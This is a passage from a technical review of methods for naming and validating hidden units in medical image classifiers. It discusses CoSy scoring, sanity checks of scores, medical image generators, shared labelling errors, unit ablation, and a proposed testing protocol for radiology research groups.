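Specialists also need time to prepare a vocabulary. Four neuroradiologists spent more than six months and read over 1,000 reports before settling their categories and labelling rules. That is far more work than replacing CLIP-Dissect's text file with another list, although a list for naming units may not need such detailed rules.

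Public reports are scarce too, and a collection shrinks quickly once researchers select for one finding. *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, 2025) started with 3,996 chest X-rays and reports from the public Open-i collection. Selecting frontal images and balancing those with and without an effusion left 230 for training and 70 for testing.

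Chest X-rays still have the best resources, including the MIMIC-CXR dataset and several vision-language models. Researchers can therefore name a unit with two labelling models and check whether the names agree. General biomedical models cover more kinds of image, but many accept only small images, and shrinking a whole mammogram to fit would remove most calcifications.

### The assumptions compared

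The last column names the studies that support the entries. Entries with no study listed follow from the arithmetic above or from how doctors use the images.

| Assumption | Chest X-rays | Mammograms | Skin photographs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern is large enough to locate | Hearts yes, small nodules no | Not single calcifications | Usually | Lu and Perer (mammograms) |
| The concept has an outline | Usually | Not density | Usually | Salahuddin and colleagues (mammograms) |
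| The concept is either present or absent | Not heart size | Not density | Not lesion size | Graziani and colleagues (tissue and retina only) |
| One image is enough | Not for "unchanged" | Not for "stable" | Not for a changing mole | Ko and Park (X-rays); Salahuddin and colleagues (mammograms) |
| Things that appear together also appear apart | Too rarely for drains and pneumothorax | Unclear | Usually, but black circles can mislead | Pedersen and colleagues (X-rays); *Ensuring medical AI safety* (skin) |
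| The text describes what is visible | Often not | Often not | Often only a diagnosis | Abbasi and colleagues (X-rays) |
| Each concept has many examples | Not hernia | Probably not architectural distortion | Not rare diagnoses | Baltruschat and colleagues (X-rays) |
| The images differ widely | No | No | No, with a similarity of 0.96 between paired images | Bouanani and colleagues (skin) |
| A separate model supplies the names | Yes, in MAMMI | Not in the main experiment | No | Kim and colleagues (X-rays); Salahuddin and colleagues (mammograms); Bouanani and colleagues (skin) |

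## How to test whether a unit's name is right

Any of these problems can give a unit a plausible but wrong name, so researchers need to check the name. For a unit named "calcification", they need to test whether calcifications activate it, whether little else does, and whether the network uses it to reach its answer. They can test the first two by showing the network images, but testing the third requires changing the network.

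### Names that are too broad or too narrow

In this invented example, a unit responds to calcifications of every kind. The test set has 20 mammogram patches. Two show vascular calcifications, two show other calcifications, four show metal biopsy clips, and 12 show ordinary tissue. The unit is active on the four patches with calcifications.

| Name | Active patches that fit the name | Patches fitting the name that are active | IoU |
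|---|---|---|---|
| vascular calcification | 2 of 4 (0.5) | 2 of 2 (1) | 0.5 |
| calcification | 4 of 4 (1) | 4 of 4 (1) | 1 |
| bright spot | 4 of 4 (1) | 4 of 8 (0.5) | 0.5 |

"Bright spot" gets a perfect score in the second column even though it is too broad, and "vascular calcification" gets one in the third even though it is too narrow. Only the right name gets a perfect score in both columns, and therefore in IoU, which is computed here over patches instead of pixels.

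*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, calls the second column recall and the third precision, because it treats the name as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Papers that treat the unit as a detector of the finding use the two terms the other way round. In clinical terms, the second column is the unit's positive predictive value and the third is its sensitivity.

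Measuring recall takes little work because someone only has to label the images that activate the unit. Most human checks of names, including the radiologist's check in Mammo-CLIP Dissect, therefore measure recall or something close to it.

Names given to real units can be too narrow or too broad. "Calcification" is too narrow for a polysemantic unit that also responds to masses, and "close-up" is too broad for a unit that responds to nail streaks.

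### CoSy: generating images from a name

To measure a name's precision, researchers need images that fit the name. A naming method that can return any phrase may return one for which nobody has collected images. CoSy, a benchmark by Kopf and colleagues, generates the images instead.

1. A text-to-image model draws pictures from the name. Kopf and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL and drew 50 pictures per name.
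2. The target network processes these pictures and a control set of real photographs. The method averages each activation map to get one number per image.
3. Two scores compare the generated pictures with the controls.

One score is the AUC, the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a control photograph. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\text{mean on generated pictures}-\text{mean on controls}}{\text{standard deviation on controls}}$$

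If the controls have a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the generated pictures have a mean of 3, the MAD is 4. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so one extreme value can't inflate it. The MAD also reflects how much more strongly the unit responds.

Kopf and colleagues first tested the scores on 50 output units of each of four networks. For ResNet-18, the right class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while randomly chosen class names had 0.47 and −0.11. The scores clearly separated the two, but this is an easy test because a random class name usually describes something very different. Separating "fine pleomorphic calcifications" from "coarse calcifications" would be much harder.

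They then compared naming methods on hidden units. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, INVERT, which chooses names from a dataset's labels, had the highest AUC (0.96, compared with 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect). CLIP-Dissect had the highest MAD (4.98, compared with 4.62). INVERT chooses names by AUC, which may explain its lead on that measure.

MILAN's AUC was 0.44, no better than guessing. Its names were often abstract, such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard for a text-to-image model to draw. A low score can therefore mean either that the name is wrong or that the generated pictures don't match it. This matters for X-rays, where "pale area" might describe a unit accurately but still score low.

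Newer studies still use this approach. For example, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) measures the share of generated pictures that activate a unit above its own top-1% threshold.

CoSy reveals when a unit responds to everything, because the control photographs activate it as strongly as the generated pictures do. It is much less likely to reveal that a unit also responds to a second, rarer pattern. If a unit responds to both calcifications and masses, and few controls show either, the name "calcification" will still have an AUC close to 1.

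### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested whether 18 such scores can detect names that are too broad or too narrow. They took a unit's correct labels, which mark the images that fit its name, and altered them in two ways.

- In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the labels, which makes the name too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they added labels to random images until there were twice as many, which makes the name too broad.

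A useful score should fall in both tests. They counted the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if this share exceeded 90% in every test. The tests covered real units from vision and language models as well as simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for real units:

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
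|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails on broad names |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails on narrow names |
| AUC as used in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails on narrow names |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails on narrow names |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails on both |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

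The F1 score and cosine similarity also passed, although cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation. The skin-lesion study's simulation correlation score uses one of the measures that passed.

Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images show a finding and a unit is active on exactly those 100, the kind of AUC that CoSy uses is 1. Removing half the labels makes 50 of the active images count as controls, but there are 9,950 controls in total, so the AUC falls only to 0.9975. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. For a finding as rare as hernia in ChestX-ray14, which is present in 0.2% of the images, the AUC would fall by only 0.0005.

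Generated images make incomplete labels hard to avoid. The pictures generated from the name count as positive and all the controls as negative, even though some controls may show the same thing. AUC and MAD change little when labels are missing, but for the same reason they can't detect a name that is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score. Another option is to have a separate model label every image, including the controls.

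They also compared the scores on units whose right names are known, mostly output units. Correlation was best at ranking right names above wrong ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for MAD and 0.67 for recall. They warn that passing the two tests doesn't guarantee a score is good.

### Medical image generators

In 2024, Kopf and colleagues identified healthcare as a next step for CoSy, but Bouanani and colleagues still had no image generator for their skin-lesion study. Medical image generators exist, but no published study seems to have used one to test unit names.

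*CSEval* (2026), a framework for checking the clinical meaning of generated images, cites LesionGen, a concept-guided image generator for dermatology. Several generators exist for chest X-rays. ChexGen, described in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025), accepts descriptions of up to 120 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 77 for earlier models. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) uses one vocabulary of clinical concepts to annotate both real and synthetic images, which could make it easier to match generated images to unit names.

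*RoentMod* (2025) may suit unit testing best because it edits real X-rays instead of generating new ones. Its developers took 100 X-rays with no documented disease and made eight edited copies of each, adding a different finding to each copy. Two radiologists read the 800 edited images, so the developers could compare what the radiologists saw with what the prompts requested. Someone testing an "effusion" unit could compare the unit's activation before and after an effusion is added. The patient and most of the image would stay the same, so a rise in activation would be easier to interpret than a difference between two groups of patients.

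However, a unit may respond to signs that an image is artificial. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones, and were right 96.7% of the time when they voted together. Generated images could activate units either more or less than real ones do. Kopf and colleagues found that generated photographs activated output units slightly more than real ones of the same class. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found the opposite tendency in hidden units. In one comparison, the real image activated more units than its generated counterpart in 68.1% of pairs.

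Using generated images as controls would help, because both groups would have the same artificial look. In the X-ray example, the control could be an X-ray edited to add a different finding.

A generator can also learn which findings appear together. If most of its training X-rays with a pneumothorax contain a drain, it may draw a drain whenever the prompt mentions pneumothorax. A unit that detects drains would then pass the test for "pneumothorax". Radiologists would have to check the generated images for both the requested finding and additions like this.

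*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a simpler way to create test images, although the method is meant to improve training. The method cuts a finding out of an annotated scan and pastes it into a healthy one. The matching negative image uses another healthy scan instead. This gives researchers more control over what they add, but it requires a mask for each finding and wouldn't work for breast density or an enlarged heart.

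### When the scorer repeats the labelling model's mistake

A scoring model can replace expert labels only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model that supplied the names. In an invented example, a unit responds to chest drains, but the labelling model confuses drains with pneumothorax and names the unit "pneumothorax". Of 100 X-rays, 40 show a drain, and 20 of those still show a pneumothorax. Another 10 show an untreated pneumothorax. A scoring model that also confuses the two would count the 20 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax as evidence that the name is right.

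If the same model then labels the test images, it marks the 40 X-rays with a drain as "pneumothorax". The unit is active on exactly those 40, so the IoU is 1. Radiologists label 30 X-rays as having a pneumothorax. The unit is active on 20 of these and on 20 without one, so the IoU with their labels is 20/50, or 0.4. Using more images or a better formula wouldn't correct the first score.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, MedGemma 27B describes a feature, then a second copy of the model receives the same images and has to pick that description out of five. Any mistake that MedGemma makes consistently will make the second copy more likely to choose the first copy's description. The four wrong descriptions come from randomly chosen features, so the second copy may sometimes need only to recognise the type of scan. The test shows whether a description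 is specific enough to be recognised, but not whether the feature responds to the same thing in new images.

Using separate models for naming and scoring, as in the skin-lesion study, is better than using one model for both, but the two can still share errors if they learned from similar images and text. Two models that each mislabel 20% of images would both be wrong on only 4% if their errors were independent, but on as many as 20% if they had learned the same mistakes.

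### Why output units are a poor guide

A method that works on output units, such as the 14 used to test MAMMI, may still fail on hidden ones. Each output unit has one known name that researchers can put in the concept set. A hidden unit may respond to several things, to a texture without a common name, or to something missing from the concept set. This fits CoSy's results on ResNet-18, where all four methods compared scored lower in early layers, although part of the decline may come from the difficulty of drawing simple patterns.

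Oikarinen, Yan and Weng express the same reservation about their own comparison of scores, since output units may differ systematically from hidden ones. They are more confident in the missing and extra labels tests, which gave consistent results for both kinds of unit.

In medicine, even the known name may be wrong, as with a "pneumothorax" output that really responds to drains.

### Switching units off and on

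These image tests don't show whether the network uses a unit. To find out, researchers can set the unit's activation map to zero, run the rest of the network, and measure how the output changes. They can also keep only a chosen group of units and set the rest to zero. Nakka did both with Mammo-SAE's latents.

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, named units in a VGG-16 network that separates healthy chest X-rays from those with a pleural effusion. They trained the network on just 400 images from CheXpert. A separate model located nine regions of the chest, such as the heart's outline and the collarbones. Each of the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer received a region's name if its active area overlapped that region with an IoU above 0.5 in more than 70% of the images.

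About 19% of the units received a name. The researchers then switched off different groups and measured the network's accuracy, where guessing would give 50%:

| Units left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 96.2% |
| All named units (19%) | 94.3% |
| All unnamed units (81%) | 93.0% |
| Random sets of unnamed units, up to the same number as the named ones | at most about 78% |
| Units for the heart's outline, the upper mediastinum (the area above the heart) and both lung roots | 92.0% |
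| Units for the collarbones and the lower corners of the lungs | 54.8% |

The random sets are the most useful control. With equal numbers of units, the named ones kept far more of the network's accuracy than the unnamed ones. But the unnamed units together reached 93.0%, so removing every named unit lowers accuracy by only about three percentage points. The information is spread over many units, so switching off a single one may have little effect even if the network normally uses it.

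The last row is surprising because fluid from an effusion usually collects in the lower corners of the lungs. The network may rely on other signs, such as a blurred heart border. The model that located the regions was also less accurate in these corners, so some units that respond there may not have received the right name.

The accuracies were probably measured on the training images. All of them except the 78%, which is approximate, match a whole number of correct answers out of the 400 training images, while only the 96.2% matches a whole number out of the 80 validation images. The results may therefore be less clear on new patients.

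Ngan and colleagues also approximated the network with a small decision tree that uses a few units. A medical professional judged three of these units irrelevant to effusion, including two for the right collarbone. Replacing them with units for the lung roots left the tree's sensitivity at 93.0% and raised its specificity from 96.0% to 96.5%. The network itself was unchanged and could still use the collarbone units.

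An effect on the output doesn't confirm a unit's name. Switching off a unit could lower the pneumothorax score whether the unit detects chest drains or pneumothorax itself. Researchers can test which name fits better by comparing the effect across images. If switching off the unit lowers the score for X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, and not for those with a pneumothorax but no drain, "drain" is the better name.

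### A protocol for a research group

A group with a trained classifier, an archive of images and two or three radiologists could combine these tests. It should first pick about 50 units at random from one layer and settle on their names before looking at any test results. With 50 units, an estimate that 70% of the names are right has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

1. **Label held-out images.** The images should come from patients who appear in neither the probing set nor the classifier's training data. Radiologists should label what they see in the image, because reports leave findings out. The set needs look-alikes, such as biopsy clips for a calcification unit and drains without a pneumothorax.

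The group does not need to label every image if it corrects for how it chose the ones it labels. Say a unit is active on 1,000 of 10,000 mammograms, and radiologists label 100 of those and 100 of the rest. They find calcifications in 80 active images and five inactive ones. The 80 represent 800 images and the five represent 450, so 800 of 1,250 mammograms with calcifications (64%) activate the unit. Without the correction, the share would wrongly appear to be 80 of 85 (94%). Five is a small number to rely on, so a larger random sample of inactive images, shared by all 50 units, would be better. The group should report precision and recall for each name, along with one score that passes both sanity checks.

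2. **Blind the readers.** Readers shouldn't know a unit's proposed name or whether an image activated it. At least two should label each image separately, since a judgement about a whole group of images is less precise. Their agreement gives a rough limit on how detailed the names can be. If readers agree on "calcification" but not on "fine pleomorphic", the test can't support the longer name.

3. **Add random controls.** The group should give each unit another unit's name and score it in the same way. If only 5% of these swapped names score above some cut-off, that cut-off is reasonable, although two or three of 50 wrong names would still pass by luck. It should also name the units of an untrained network with the same architecture. If those names look equally medical, the labelling model is probably responsible for them. For names written by people, the control is to mix in sets of random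 images and count how often readers name those too.

4. **Use a second labelling model.** This model should have learned from a different hospital's images and reports, and should name the units from the same concept set. Where the two models disagree, radiologists should look at images that separate the two names. Where they agree, the name still has to pass the test with expert labels.

5. **Switch units off.** For each unit, the group should replace its activations with their average over images without the named finding, which disturbs the network less than setting them to zero. It should then measure the change in the output separately for images with and without the finding. The comparison is with other units that are equally active but have different names. Since networks often have several units for the same thing, the group should also switch off all units that share a name. If a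 name passes the image tests but switching off these units changes nothing, the name can stay, but nobody should use it to explain the classifier's decisions.
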